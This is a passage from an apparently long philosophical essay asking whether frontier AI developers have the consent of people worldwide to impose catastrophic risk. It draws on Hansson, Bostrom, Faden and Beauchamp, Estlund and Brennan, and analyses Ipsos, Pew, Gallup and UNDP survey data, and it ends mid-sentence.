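Weighing total benefits against total risks is too permissive, because a factory's profits could then justify poisoning its neighbours. Requiring that each person gain from every risk she bears is too strict. Under that rule, Hansson could stop a stranger from driving in Stockholm because the trip does nothing for him. Drivers can instead justify the risks they impose as an exchange, since each of them accepts the risk from other people's driving and may drive in return. Hansson extends this to exchanges of different risks. For example,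 a woman may live near a factory whose product she never buys, while people elsewhere live near a factory that makes something she uses.

Hansson argues that mutual benefit isn't enough. He imagines a society in which one class lives in safety and another does all the dangerous work, with the workers only slightly better off than they would be outside society. Everyone gains, but the arrangement is unfair. So his final rule is that people may expose someone to a risk only as part of an "equitable social system for risk-taking that works to her advantage."

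A woman who farms a small plot in rural Niger, without electricity or a smartphone, faces the same chance of dying in an AI catastrophe as an engineer in California, but so far she has gained almost nothing from AI. For the risk to be worth it to her, AI would have to bring her a large benefit she wouldn't otherwise get, such as a much better malaria vaccine.

She also can't treat the risk as part of an exchange, as drivers can when they endanger one another, because she does nothing that puts AI developers in comparable danger.

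Whether frontier AI belongs to a system that works to the farmer's advantage depends on where one system ends and another begins, and Hansson doesn't explain how to decide that. A defender of AI could count it as part of the wider system of technology, which probably does work to her advantage, since she already benefits from vaccines and fertiliser that exist because other people took risks. But by this reasoning, almost any new danger would be acceptable, because modern technology as a whole has done most people a lot of good. It makes more sense to compare the system with and without the race to superintelligence, since she could keep the vaccines either way.

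Even if AI left her a little better off, the arrangement could still be unfair, because investors and engineers would get far more for bearing the same risk. In an earlier talk, *Seven Myths of Risk*, Hansson (2000) criticized how experts treat "the poor, risk-imposed person." Mainstream economics doesn't endorse taking money from the rich to help her if they object, yet risk analysis lets other people endanger her against her will if someone else, perhaps the same rich people, benefits enough. He argues that anyone who wants to impose a risk on a particular person must justify exposing that person, not just show that the risk is acceptable overall.

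By this standard, developers can't currently justify the risk to the farmer. They might be able to if the danger were far lower and she were guaranteed a share of the gains, for example through cheap medicines. So the larger gains that people in poorer countries expect from AI could eventually count in the developers' favour.

Hansson's rule also poses a problem for people who think only the farmer herself can accept the risk. If the system were fair and good for her, developers could expose her to the danger even if she objected.

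### People who lose if AI stops

The demand for permission also applies to pausing AI, because patients whom AI might have cured could die as a result of a pause they never agreed to.

Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) makes the strongest case for taking the harm of delay seriously. Bostrom rejects the comparison with Russian roulette and says developing superintelligence is more like "risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal." The condition is ordinary mortality. His models suggest that, if only the interests of people who already exist count, even high probabilities of catastrophe are often worth accepting. Giving extra weight to the worst-off people makes the best date for superintelligence earlier still. Bostrom says that his analysis leaves out other important factors and doesn't determine which timeline would be best overall.

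The surgery comparison is awkward for anyone who wants to proceed without consent, because a surgeon may not operate on a competent adult who refuses, even if the surgeon is certain that the patient will otherwise die. Bostrom's models address whether the gamble is good for people, not whether they have agreed to it. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström, who is 58 and worries that AI will kill him before he reaches 65, calls the case for accelerating AI "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

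Critics of AI can also say that endangering people is worse than failing to benefit them. Hansson's right protects people from harm caused by other people's actions, not from disease. But a government that bans AI research blocks help from others, like a customs officer who turns back a shipment of medicine that patients are waiting for. The officer might still be right to turn it back if the cargo had a one-in-ten chance of blowing up the port.

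A rough count of lives shows how much safety a pause would have to buy. About 60 million people die each year. On the extreme assumption that superintelligence would prevent every one of those deaths, a one-year pause would cost 60 million lives. With 8.2 billion people alive, the pause would save more lives than it cost if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than

$$\frac{60\ \text{million}}{8{,}200\ \text{million}} \approx 0.7\ \text{percentage points}.$$

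If superintelligence would prevent only a tenth of deaths, the figure falls to about 0.07 points. The result doesn't change much if AI would also let people live far longer, because extinction would take those extra years from everyone. If the risk is 10 percent, a well-used year could plausibly lower it by 0.7 points. If researchers learned nothing about safety during that year, waiting would only mean more deaths. A permanent ban would need a different defence, because people would lose the benefits every year.

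## The case that uninformed approval does not count

Even if a majority could accept a risk for everyone, it would matter whether its members knew what they were accepting. Many people who like AI in India or Indonesia may never have heard that anyone thinks it could kill them. If so, their survey answers are good evidence of demand for AI products, but developers can't cite them as permission to risk a catastrophe.

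### What valid consent requires

The standard account of valid consent comes from medicine. Faden and Beauchamp (1986), in *The Concepts of Informed Consent and Competence*, start from five commonly listed elements: disclosure, understanding, voluntariness, competence and consent. They think malpractice law has shaped this list too much. For example, a doctor who needs an operation can give informed consent without any disclosure, because she already knows the risks. On their definition, a patient gives informed consent when she intentionally authorises a professional to do something, with substantial understanding and substantially free of other people's control.

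According to Faden and Beauchamp, a person who authorises an action takes on some responsibility for it and gives someone else the right to carry it out, and she must understand that she is doing this. People can submit to an action without authorising it, as a child does when spanked by the school principal, and patients often submit to doctors in much the same way.

Suppose a woman in Jakarta agrees in an Ipsos survey that products and services using AI have more benefits than drawbacks. The survey statement doesn't mention catastrophe. In 2023, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei signed a public letter about extinction, but that didn't inform her of the risk, just as a surgeon who mentions a risk at a conference hasn't disclosed it to the patient.

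She might already know about the risk, and then the missing disclosure wouldn't matter. Beauchamp and Faden's 1995 encyclopedia entry on informed consent requires patients to understand only "material" risks, the ones a reasonable patient needs to know about to choose among the alternatives. A chance that everyone dies is surely material. Awareness surveys can measure how many Indonesians have heard of it.

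Her answer does better on voluntariness, since nobody made her agree, though she faces the same risk however she answers. But she hasn't given anyone permission, and she probably doesn't think her answer makes her partly responsible for OpenAI's next model.

Telling her about the risk would fix only part of this. An AI researcher in Bangalore who knows all the executives' estimates and ticks "agree" has given an informed opinion but still hasn't authorised anything. So ignorance isn't the only problem with treating survey answers as consent, and may not be the main one. Ignorance still matters because it undermines the obvious fallback argument that people who like AI would give permission if someone asked them properly.

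### Three ways to treat uninformed answers

People who object to uninformed approval disagree about what to do with it. The mildest option is to leave uninformed answers out of the count. A more ambitious one is to replace them with hypothetical consent, meaning what those respondents would agree to if they knew the risk. The strictest is to treat everyone who hasn't given informed consent as having refused.

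The choice makes a large difference. Imagine a village of 100 adults, of whom 60 approve of AI development and 40 object. Only 20 know about the catastrophe risk, and they split evenly. Suppose that explaining the risk to the other 80 would change the minds of 25 of the 50 uninformed approvers and 6 of the 30 uninformed objectors. Approval would then fall from 60 to $10 + 25 + 6 = 41$.

| Treatment of uninformed answers | Approve | Do not approve | Share approving |
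|---|---|---|---|
| Count them as given | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| Leave them out | 10 | 10 | 50% |
| Replace them with hypothetical consent | 41 | 59 | 41% |
| Treat them as refusals | 10 | 90 | 10% |

Leaving out uninformed answers is simple, but the people who remain may not resemble the village. *The Case for Modelled Democracy* (Ahlstrom-Vij, 2022) discusses surveys that use hard questions to screen out people without informed opinions. The political scientist Scott Althaus found that this mostly removes people from particular demographic groups, so the remaining answers may not represent those groups' needs and values. In the village, the 20 who know about catastrophe risk might be the teachers and the people with good phones.

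Hypothetical consent keeps everyone in the count. Doctors often call it "presumed consent", a term the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as ambiguous. It can mean that the patient has presumably agreed, which is usually false, or that she presumably would agree if she were able to decide, which may well be true. Doctors use the second idea for unconscious patients because they can't ask them in time. They may not skip asking a conscious patient just because they are confident of her answer. Most of the world's eight billion people can likewise answer for themselves, although asking them all is hard.

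Edmundson (2011), in *Consent & Its Cousins*, notes that counting hypothetical agreement as consent has seemed untrue to the core idea that consent is given willingly. In other words, a prediction that someone would agree to a plan can be a good reason to think it serves her, but it doesn't mean she has agreed.

Someone also has to work out what people would agree to. Ahlstrom-Vij proposes a statistical method based on Althaus's work. Researchers ask people for their political preferences, record details such as age, income and religion, and test their political knowledge. They then fit a model that, in its simplest form, estimates each person's chance of supporting a policy as

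$$P(\text{support}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a + bk + c_1x_1 + \cdots + c_mx_m)}},$$

where $k$ is the person's knowledge score, the $x$ terms are the personal details, and the researchers estimate $a$, $b$ and the $c$ terms from the survey. Next they raise everyone's $k$ to the maximum, leave the rest alone, and average the new probabilities. Applied to a survey of 2,194 people in the UK, the method raised support for staying in the European Union from 49.4 to 54.5 percent. Ahlstrom-Vij would let everyone vote and then have the modelled result decide the outcome.

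This would be harder for catastrophe risk. The model relies on informed people who resemble the uninformed ones, and a poor rural district may have hardly any. People who have read about AI catastrophe may also have done so because they were already worried, in which case the effect of their temperament would be counted as an effect of knowledge. Knowledge of the risk is also harder to test than knowledge of who leads a foreign government, because there is no agreed answer to how likely AI is to kill everyone.

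Treating missing consent as refusal avoids these problems, but it can lead to a false description. In the village, 90 people haven't given informed permission, but they haven't all refused, since 50 of them said they approve. The distinction doesn't matter to a developer who needs each person's permission, but it matters a great deal to anyone who claims, as Anthony Aguirre does, that humanity has found the risk unacceptable.

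### Uninformed fear

The objection to counting uninformed approval applies equally to uninformed fear. A pensioner in Ohio who tells Pew that she is more concerned than excited about AI may be thinking of lost jobs, faked videos or a film about killer robots. She may know no more about frontier models than a woman in Jakarta who approves of AI. Critics need a better reason than preference to count her answer and discount the other woman's.

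This symmetry objection considerably weakens the critics' case. If the test is strict enough to disqualify most approval in Asia, it probably disqualifies most of the worry in America too. The Future of Life Institute gave its American respondents short descriptions of the key terms, which is more than Ipsos did, but reading a definition of superintelligence hardly amounts to substantial understanding. Critics could reply that Americans know more about the risk, but they would need better evidence than the fact that Americans live near the companies building AI.

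The usual reply is that consent has to meet standards that refusal doesn't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a competent adult who refuses a safe and useful operation because of a simple misunderstanding, with no time to correct it. The doctors may not strap him to the bed and operate, even though his refusal is uninformed and the same misunderstanding would have invalidated his consent.

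On this reasoning, developers don't have the pensioner's permission, even if her fear of killer robots is silly. They don't have the Jakarta woman's either, because her approval was uninformed. Discarding every uninformed answer on both sides therefore weakens the developers' position more, because they want to do something to other people and are left with almost no one's permission. This asymmetry reply requires giving up Aguirre's claim that people have said no, and leaves only the weaker complaint that nobody has properly said yes.

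Medical practice gives the reply some further support. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that strict consent matters more when an intervention is risky, high-impact and controversial, and when the practitioner has conflicting interests and little supervision. Frontier developers fit that description well. But the same entry points out that governments change traffic rules, with large effects on deaths, and nobody thinks each citizen has to consent. Frontier AI can hurt a person as much as surgery can, but it affects whole populations, as traffic policy does, so medical practice alone can't settle the question.

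The philosopher David Estlund (2005), in *Political Authority and the Tyranny of Non-Consent*, questions why consent can be void while refusal never is. In his example, a flight attendant helping the injured after a plane crash tells a passenger named Joe to do as she says, and Joe wrongly refuses to accept her authority. Estlund thinks Joe must obey her anyway, since it would be strange if he could escape the duty by being despicable. When refusing would be wrong, people can come under authority as if they had agreed, which Estlund calls normative consent.

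A supporter of AI could put the objectors in Joe's position. If AI would save millions of sick children, refusing it might be wrong, and perhaps a wrongful refusal shouldn't count. But in *Democratic Authority*, Estlund (2008) doesn't treat every wrongful refusal as void. He compares a roommate who never lets anyone play the stereo with a car owner who selfishly won't lend a friend the car. The roommate's refusals eventually lose their force, but the friend still may not take the car. One possible difference is that ignoring the car owner's refusal would permit someone to interfere with another person's property. Estlund suspects this isn't quite the right place to draw the line, but if it is roughly right, it helps the objectors, because exposing people to a chance of death is much closer to interfering with them than playing music is.

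### Where the reply depends on a default

The asymmetry reply rests on a premise that is easy to miss. Set out in full, it runs:

1. It is wrong to do something that requires other people's permission without getting it.
2. Developing frontier AI requires the permission of the people it endangers.
3. Uninformed approval is not permission.
4. So it is wrong to develop frontier AI until informed people permit it.

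Someone who wants AI could argue in the same way that stopping frontier AI requires the permission of the people who would lose its benefits, that uninformed disapproval is not permission, and that stopping it is therefore wrong until informed people permit it. Anyone who accepts the original argument but rejects this one has to hold that only development needs permission, which means treating "no AI development" as the default.

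Calling something the default doesn't show that it is one. The default today, in the ordinary sense of what will happen if nobody intervenes, is that companies carry on developing AI. Critics need a moral sense of the word, and Estlund's discussion of political authority suggests why this is tricky. People often say that being free of authority is the default. If they mean that nobody has authority without consent, they are assuming what they set out to prove. If they mean only that authority needs some justification, something other than consent could provide it.

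The same goes for AI. "No development is the default" might mean that nobody may impose the risk without consent, which a defender of AI denies. Or it might mean that developers owe everyone a good justification, which is much easier to accept. But developers could then try to justify the risk by pointing to cures, or to approval by a legitimate government, without getting each person's informed consent.

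A better reason for the default is that a company needs no permission to leave a model unbuilt. If OpenAI decides not to train a more powerful model, it doesn't endanger anyone or take anything that people already have. Waiting also keeps the choice open, except for people who die in the meantime. These are decent reasons for a company to hold back when it lacks permission.

The case is weaker when a government forces everyone to stop. A ban prevents researchers from doing work they want to do and customers from buying what they want to buy, and the government has to justify that. The danger may be an excellent justification, since governments often forbid dangerous activities without asking everyone who would have enjoyed them, but then the missing consent adds little to the argument. Withdrawing AI that people already use would be even harder to defend as a default. A clinic in northern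 Nigeria that relies on an existing chatbot would lose it, whereas a halt to more powerful models would leave it running.

### Rule by the educated

Even with a good argument for the default, it is uncomfortable to tell people in poorer countries that their opinions don't count because they don't know enough. Colonial governments justified their rule with much the same reasoning. In political philosophy, the proposal most closely resembles epistocracy, a system in which political power, including the right to vote, depends on knowledge or competence.

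Jason Brennan defends a moderate version of this view in *The Right to a Competent Electorate* (2011). He begins with a jury that pays no attention during a trial and convicts the defendant anyway. He argues that enforcing the verdict would be unjust even if it happened to be correct, because people have a right not to be exposed to undue risk through careless decisions. Voters, like juries, impose decisions on people who can't opt out. Brennan concludes that voters should have to show some competence, perhaps by passing an exam on basic social science and facts about the candidates.

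Critics of AI developers start from a right very similar to the one Brennan invokes. If it is wrong for a company to gamble with people's lives, it seems wrong for an ignorant majority to approve the gamble on behalf of those who object. Anyone drawn to the imposition argument should therefore find Brennan's at least a little tempting. But people who find his conclusion repugnant have a reason to be careful about discarding uninformed answers.

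Estlund's best-known reply is that knowing better doesn't give a person authority. In Cato Unbound's *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (2006), Estlund asks, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A nutritionist may know what someone should eat and still have no right to lock the fridge. Brennan accepts this but says it doesn't address the argument, which is only that incompetent people should not have power over others, not that experts should.

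Estlund also objects to tests of competence because the people who pass may share a bias that cancels out the benefit of their knowledge. With political exams, Estlund worries about biases related to race, class and gender, and about biases nobody has noticed yet. The people who know most about AI catastrophe are likely to be richer and better educated than average, and many work in the industry or campaign against it. They have less to gain from a cheap AI doctor than a villager a day's journey from a clinic. Brennan concedes that reasonable people could object to any exam, but still thinks restricting the vote would be less unjust than letting everyone vote.

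In *The distribution of authority*, Quong (2010) argues that epistocracy involves no more authority than democracy does, at least not in a way that would make it harder to justify. According to Quong, Estlund implicitly assumes that an equal distribution of power is easier to justify than an unequal one. Quong thinks this assumption is defensible but that Estlund hasn't defended it.

How close this comes to epistocracy depends on what happens to the uninformed answers. Leaving them out comes close, since the informed 20 in the village then speak for all 100. Hypothetical consent shifts power to whoever runs the model of what people would say if they were informed. Treating missing consent as refusal seems the least like epistocracy, because no expert gets to accept the risk for a farmer who hasn't heard of it. But it means that an uninformed person in Ohio who says no gets the result they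 want, while one in Jakarta who says yes does not. Many of the people denied what they want would be poor and would have hoped AI would help them.

When a doctor learns that a patient has misunderstood a serious risk, the doctor should explain it again and ask what she wants, rather than ignore her or decide for her. Likewise, people who think that approval in populous countries is uninformed should want someone to tell these populations about the risk and then respect their answer, even if they still approve.

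### Who decides who is informed

Anyone who explains the risk has to choose what to explain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists three legal standards for what doctors must tell patients. The professional standard requires them to mention what doctors conventionally mention. The reasonable person standard requires what a reasonable patient would find relevant, and the individual standard requires what this patient would find relevant given her values.

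The professional standard would be a poor choice for AI, because it would let the industry decide what the public needs to know. The individual standard is the most respectful, but nobody can tailor an explanation to each of eight billion people. That leaves the standard of what a reasonable person would want to know, which presumably includes the possible cures as well as the chance of dying. Campaigners and companies would still fight over the wording. *The promise and peril of epistocracy* (2019), a critique of Brennan's later work, suggests that epistocracy's biggest problem may be that nobody has the knowledge needed to make it work well. A global test of who understands AI would have the same problem.

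Experts also disagree about the probability of catastrophe. The three executives' estimates run from 10 to 25 percent, other people who follow AI closely dismiss the danger, and, as Häggström points out, nobody can estimate the probability reliably. If being informed means knowing the true probability, then nobody is informed, including the people building the models.

That standard is too high, though. A volunteer can validly consent to test a new drug whose side effects scientists haven't discovered yet, as long as the researcher doesn't hide the uncertainty. So a person could consent to AI development while knowing only that some of its builders put the chance of catastrophe at one in ten or higher, that others think it negligible, and that nobody can measure it. This is a modest amount to learn. The wording could still push people either way, for example by leading with the highest estimate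 or with the most dismissive expert. But expert disagreement doesn't make informed consent impossible, and people still need to be told about it.

### Leaving the decision to a government

Most people don't want to study AI risk, and perhaps they don't have to. Faden and Beauchamp allow that a patient could authorise her doctor to make all her medical decisions without understanding each treatment, as long as she understands that she is handing over the choice. In a similar example from Brennan, Sally knows nothing about the candidates in an election but votes for the ones her clever and reasonable sister endorses, and that may be enough to make her a competent voter. In the same way, people who have never heard of catastrophe risk might validly leave it to a government that has.

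This middle position counts a farmer's vote as much as a professor's, so it isn't epistocracy, and it lets officials spend months on a question that most voters would give five minutes. But bioethicists are usually wary of patients who agree in advance to any treatment, and delegation is easier to accept when people can take it back. A government can accept the AI risk on its citizens' behalf only if they have authorized it to make that kind of decision and can replace it if they dislike the result. It must also understand the risk and actually decide to accept it.

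In China, citizens can't choose or remove their national government in a competitive election. Gillespie and colleagues found that most people there have at least moderate confidence in the government's use of AI, but that confidence doesn't authorise it, just as a patient's confidence in her surgeon doesn't authorise an operation that would go ahead whatever she said. Silence can sometimes count as consent, as when a patient holds out her arm for a blood test, but that is because she could pull it away.

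Estlund's normative consent allows a government to have authority over people who never agreed to it, but he limits it to the duty to obey. It doesn't permit anyone to do anything to the people who have that duty. Even if a Chinese citizen ought to obey her government's laws, it wouldn't follow that the government may accept a one-in-ten chance of death for her.

India, Indonesia and Nigeria elect their governments. A winner's AI policy isn't illegitimate just because AI played little part in the campaign, since voters expect governments to handle matters that nobody mentioned, such as a new disease. A general mandate is plausibly enough for decisions about school software or data centre subsidies, but much less plausibly for a gamble with every citizen's life, because higher stakes should require more specific permission. Häggström's demand for elections centred on AI risk would be excessive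 for most technology policy, but it looks about right for a gamble of this kind.

Even a government with a perfect mandate would have to act on it to accept the risk for its people. Nigeria can't do that by standing by while American and Chinese companies build the models, and a declaration like the one in New Delhi isn't enough either. Delegation would need something more like a treaty that names the risk and lets each government accept or refuse it. Whether one refusal should block everyone else is the veto problem again, though it is more manageable with about 200 governments than with eight billion people. A government's answer might also surprise optimistic voters. Indonesia's government could study the executives' estimates and refuse, even though 77 percent of the Indonesians Ipsos surveyed like AI products.

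## How well surveys capture opinion in China, India, Indonesia and Nigeria

The 77 percent figure for Indonesia comes from an online Ipsos survey of about 500 people. Ipsos also surveyed about 1,000 people each in India and mainland China online, but did not survey Nigeria. In the weighted result of 70 percent, these roughly 2,500 people represent more than three billion others, so the result depends a good deal on who they were.

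### Who Ipsos reached

Ipsos warns that its samples in China, India and Indonesia are more urban, educated or affluent than the population. This is clearest in India, where Ipsos (2026) drew all 1,000 respondents from "NCCS A", the top class in a system that marketers use to sort households by the main earner's education and the consumer goods the household owns. In Ipsos' *71% Indians Say AI’s Societal Benefits Outweigh Environmental Costs* (2026), the head of Ipsos India, Suresh Ramalingam, says the findings show the views of a higher socio-economic class and are "more urban centric."

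Seventy-eight percent of these respondents told Ipsos that AI had significantly changed their daily life in the past three to five years. By contrast, Microsoft estimates that 15.4 percent of people aged 15 to 64 across the developing world used a generative AI tool in early 2026, according to The Star's *AI use surges globally but rich-poor divide widens, Microsoft says* (2026). A farm labourer in Bihar who has never been online could not have taken part in the Ipsos survey.

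The small number of respondents is a lesser problem. If Ipsos had picked its 500 Indonesians at random from the whole population, the margin of error on 77 percent would be under 4 points. The error from leaving people out can be much larger. If a survey can reach only a fraction $c$ of the population, its result is too high by

$$(1 - c)(p_{\text{reached}} - p_{\text{missed}}),$$

where the two $p$ terms are the shares who agree among people the survey can and can't reach. Suppose that 30 percent of Indians resemble the Ipsos respondents, of whom 80 percent agree that AI products have more benefits than drawbacks, and that only 50 percent of other Indians would agree. The error would then be $0.7 \times 30 = 21$ points, and the true figure would be 59 percent. Questioning a million more people from the same class wouldn't reduce it.

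### Pew's face-to-face interviews

*How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports on nationally representative surveys that Pew ran in 25 countries in the first half of 2025. In India, Indonesia and Nigeria, Pew interviewed people face to face in their homes, so those without internet access could take part. Pew did not cover China, where foreign researchers need an approved local partner and government permission to run a survey.

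The interviewers described AI in one sentence, as something designed to learn tasks that humans typically do, such as recognising speech or pictures, and then asked how much people had heard or read about it. In India, 14 percent said a lot, 32 percent a little and 35 percent nothing at all, while 19 percent gave no answer. In Indonesia, 18 percent had heard a lot and 43 percent nothing. In Nigeria, 17 percent had heard a lot and 32 percent nothing. In the United States, 47 percent had heard a lot and 5 percent nothing.

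Pew also asked whether the increased use of AI in daily life made people more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally concerned and excited. The table weights the answers by the same United Nations population estimates as the earlier Ipsos calculation.

| Country | Population (millions) | More concerned | Equally both | More excited | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 1,438 | 19% | 39% | 16% | 26% |
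| Indonesia | 281 | 32% | 49% | 14% | 5% |
| Nigeria | 228 | 24% | 36% | 20% | 20% |
| United States | 343 | 50% | 38% | 10% | 1% |
| Other 21 countries (weighted) | 1,258 | 36% | 44% | 15% | 5% |
| All 25, population-weighted | 3,548 | 29% | 41% | 15% | 14% |
| All 25, country average | | 35% | 43% | 16% | 6% |

The weighted share who are more concerned, for example, is

$$\frac{1438 \times 19\% + 281 \times 32\% + 228 \times 24\% + 343 \times 50\% + 1258 \times 36\%}{3548} \approx 29\%.$$

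Counting each person equally gives an optimistic majority of 70 percent in the Ipsos survey but no majority for any answer in Pew's. In the Pew survey, this weighting lowers concern from 35 to 29 percent, but it also lowers excitement slightly, from 16 to 15 percent. The share with no answer rises instead, from 6 to 14 percent, and about three quarters of those people live in India.

The absence of China can't explain the difference. If Pew had surveyed China and every single person there had been more excited than concerned, the weighted share would still have been only

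$$\frac{535 + 1423}{3548 + 1423} \approx 39\%,$$

where 535 million is the number of more excited people in the other 25 countries. China could change which side is ahead, though. Excited people would outnumber concerned ones overall if they led by about 36 points in China, which is quite possible given how positive its people are in other surveys.

The Pew data doesn't give critics of AI developers much support either. Anthony Aguirre's claim that humanity finds the risk unacceptable requires a majority, but only 29 percent of people in the data are mainly concerned about the use of AI in daily life, which is a milder view. Excluding people who gave no answer raises that to only 34 percent. By far the most common response is a mixture of concern and excitement.

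A larger Pew survey from 2026 shows a similar pattern. Pew interviewed more than 50,000 people between February and June, according to *Do people trust China more than the US on AI?* (The News International, 2026). *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) reports growing awareness of AI across 37 countries and growing concern in some of them. The excited outnumber the concerned in Ghana, Nigeria, Israel, South Korea and Bangladesh, according to a Russian summary of the results, *Люди по всему миру рассказали, чего они ожидают от ИИ* (АПН, 2026). In Nigeria, 25 percent were excited, up from 20 percent the year before. In Bangladesh, only 10 percent were excited, so at least 80 percent must have felt equally excited and concerned or given no answer.

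### Separating the sample from the question

Pew and Ipsos reached different people and asked different questions. A woman in Chennai could, without contradiction, think that AI products have more benefits than drawbacks and be as worried as she is excited about their future. Ipsos would count her as an optimist, while Pew would put her in the middle category.

The Ipsos results for India show how much the wording of a question matters, even with the same respondents. Seventy-nine percent said AI made them excited and 63 percent said it made them nervous, so at least 42 percent said both, and at most 37 percent were excited without being nervous. Some of those who felt both would still have answered "more excited than concerned" to Pew's question, but many would probably have chosen "equally". A good part of the 80 percent majority might therefore disappear under Pew's question, even among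 affluent urban Indians.

American results give a rough estimate of the size of this effect. Ipsos found that 38 percent of Americans saw more benefits than drawbacks, and Pew found that 10 percent were more excited than concerned, a gap of 28 points. Nearly all Americans are online, so an internet survey leaves out a far smaller share of them than of Indians, and most of the American gap presumably comes from the difference in questions. The gap in India is 64 points, between 80 and 16 percent.

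How much of those 64 points comes from the sample depends on how the wording effect carries over from one country to the other. If the change of question costs 28 points everywhere, then the affluent Indians in the Ipsos survey would give 52 percent on Pew's question. The remaining 36 points, from 52 down to 16, would come from the sample. If the change of question instead shrinks every result in the same proportion, they would give

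$$80\% \times \frac{10}{38} \approx 21\%,$$

and the sample would account for only 5 points. Indonesia gives almost the same range, from 6 to 35 points.

The 52 percent figure looks high, because the country with the largest share of people more excited than concerned in Pew's 2025 survey was Israel, at 29 percent. But the share was 46 percent among Israelis under 35, so a privileged group of Indians might reach 52 percent. On either assumption, the wording accounts for at least 28 of the 64 points. A better estimate would require asking the same random sample of Indians both questions.

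A survey that reaches only well-connected people will tend to make a country look keener on AI than it is, though the size of this effect is less clear. In the Ipsos survey, 82 percent of Indians said they understood what AI is, while only 46 percent of those in Pew's had heard even a little about it. Ipsos did its fieldwork a year later, and people like to claim understanding, but neither is likely to explain all of the 36-point difference. Poushter and colleagues also found that people who are online almost constantly are more likely than others to be mainly excited about AI. In South Korea, 39 percent of people who had heard a lot about AI were more excited than concerned, compared with 19 percent of those who had heard a little.

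The year between the surveys doesn't help explain the gap in optimism. Ipsos' average across countries fell over that year, so a Pew-style survey at the later date would hardly have found an enthusiastic majority.

In September 2026, five days after Pew, Gallup published results that seem to contradict Pew's. *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that more adults felt positive than negative about AI in 34 of 37 countries. People in Western countries still expressed high levels of worry, according to *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026). Gallup and Pew didn't survey the same 37 countries, which could explain part of the contrast.

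Gallup's questions could explain more of it. In *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI*, Lau and Nugroho describe test interviews with 48 people in Colombia, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom. Gallup first asked whether AI made people more hopeful or more worried about the future, and many refused to choose. One Indian woman said she was "70% hopeful and 30% worried." Gallup switched to separate yes-or-no questions about feelings such as happiness and worry, so people could report several at once.

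Two of Gallup's other choices probably raised the positive share. It doesn't ask people who haven't heard of AI about their attitudes toward it, and in Pew's data people who know less about AI tend to be less excited about it. Gallup also defines AI through familiar uses, such as writing text and answering questions, because the people it tested found an abstract definition confusing. As a result, people are rating something like ChatGPT.

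### Telephone surveys and an older world poll

The UNDP survey's one large advantage over Pew and Ipsos is that it covered all four countries without relying on the internet. The polling company GeoPoll, commissioned by UNDP, telephoned 1,008 people in China, 1,030 in India, 1,030 in Indonesia and 1,000 in Nigeria between November 2024 and January 2025. It used web surveys only in Germany and the United States. In some countries it dialled random numbers and set quotas to match the population by age, gender and education.

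Phone surveys reach villagers with a basic handset and no internet, but they miss people without a phone, who tend to be poorer, and people too busy or suspicious to talk to a stranger. UNDP's sample also seems short of farmers. In its *2025 AI Survey About respondents* (2025), 886 of the 9,325 people with a recorded type of job worked in agriculture, a little under 10 percent, compared with about a quarter of workers worldwide. The comparison is loose, since more than half of all respondents have no recorded job type and some farm labourers may appear under "labor and support roles".

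The UNDP results suggest that optimism in poorer countries isn't confined to the affluent. In countries with low or medium human development, 70 percent of respondents expected AI to make them more productive. That group includes India and Nigeria, while China and Indonesia fall in the next group up. But a clerk in Lagos could expect AI to speed up her work and also to put her brother out of a job. The survey therefore supports the idea that people in these countries see something to gain from AI, which Pew's question hardly measures, but it can't show that they think the gains are worth the dangers.

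In 2021, before the release of ChatGPT, the World Risk Poll asked more directly whether AI would mostly help or mostly harm people in the respondent's country over the next 20 years. According to Lloyd's Register Foundation's *A Digital World*, 39 percent of people globally said it would mostly help, 28 percent said it would mostly harm, and the remaining third gave neither answer. People in countries that lead AI development were more positive.

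Optimism again leads without a majority, but the global figure is hard to interpret. Lloyd's Register Foundation presents it as the view of "the global population as a whole", which suggests that it weighted countries by population. Its summary doesn't explain the weights or state whether the poll covered China. Leaving China out could shift the figure by several points, because China has about a fifth of the world's adults. If the poll did leave it out, and 60 percent of Chinese people would have said "mostly help", including them would raise the 39 percent to about 43. Few of the people who answered in 2021 had ever talked to a chatbot, so the poll is now mainly useful as history.

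### Opinions formed on the spot

Even a survey that reaches the right people will include some who have no opinion and form one during the interview. Political scientists call such an answer a non-attitude, a term from Philip Converse's work in the 1960s. Converse studied Americans who had answered the same questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On whether the government should leave electric power and housing to private business, many people switched sides from one interview to the next, in a pattern that looked close to random. Converse concluded that a small group held firm views and most of the others were answering more or less at random. Later critics, notably the political scientist Christopher Achen, blamed much of the switching on vague questions, which even a thoughtful person might answer differently on different days.

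In the late 1970s, George Bishop and colleagues at the University of Cincinnati ruled out that excuse by asking local residents whether the government should repeal the "1975 Public Affairs Act", a law that didn't exist. About a third offered an opinion. Far fewer did when the interviewer first asked whether they had one.

Pew's results also suggest that some people gave opinions about AI without having heard of it before the survey. In India, 46 percent of people said they had heard at least a little about AI, yet 74 percent described how its growing use made them feel. So at least 28 percent described a feeling about AI without having said they had heard of it. The same subtraction gives at least 41 percent in Indonesia and at least 19 percent in Nigeria. Pew had just told these people what AI was, so some of them may have reacted sensibly to the description, but they are unlikely to have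 held the opinion for long.

Ninety-three percent of Indians answered when Pew asked whether they trusted their country to regulate AI effectively, about twice as many as had heard of AI. Seventy-one percent said they had "a lot" of trust. Many were presumably expressing confidence in India or its government, and might have given the same answer about regulating almost anything.

People with no real opinion probably bias the two surveys in different directions. Pew offers a middle answer and records people who don't respond, so these people can choose "equally" or not answer, which shrinks both the excited and the concerned shares. On a question that asks people to agree or disagree, they are more likely to choose the easier answer, usually agreement. Gallup's awareness question removes the people who know least. But people can know about AI without having used it. Lau and Nugroho found that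 many people who had heard of AI but never used it gave reasoned answers. One Indian who didn't use AI explained that the tools improve as they receive more training data.

A rough correction shows how much this could matter for the Ipsos majority. Suppose that only people who have heard of AI have a real opinion, and that in India and Indonesia they are as positive as the people Ipsos surveyed. Then the share of each population that really holds the favourable view is

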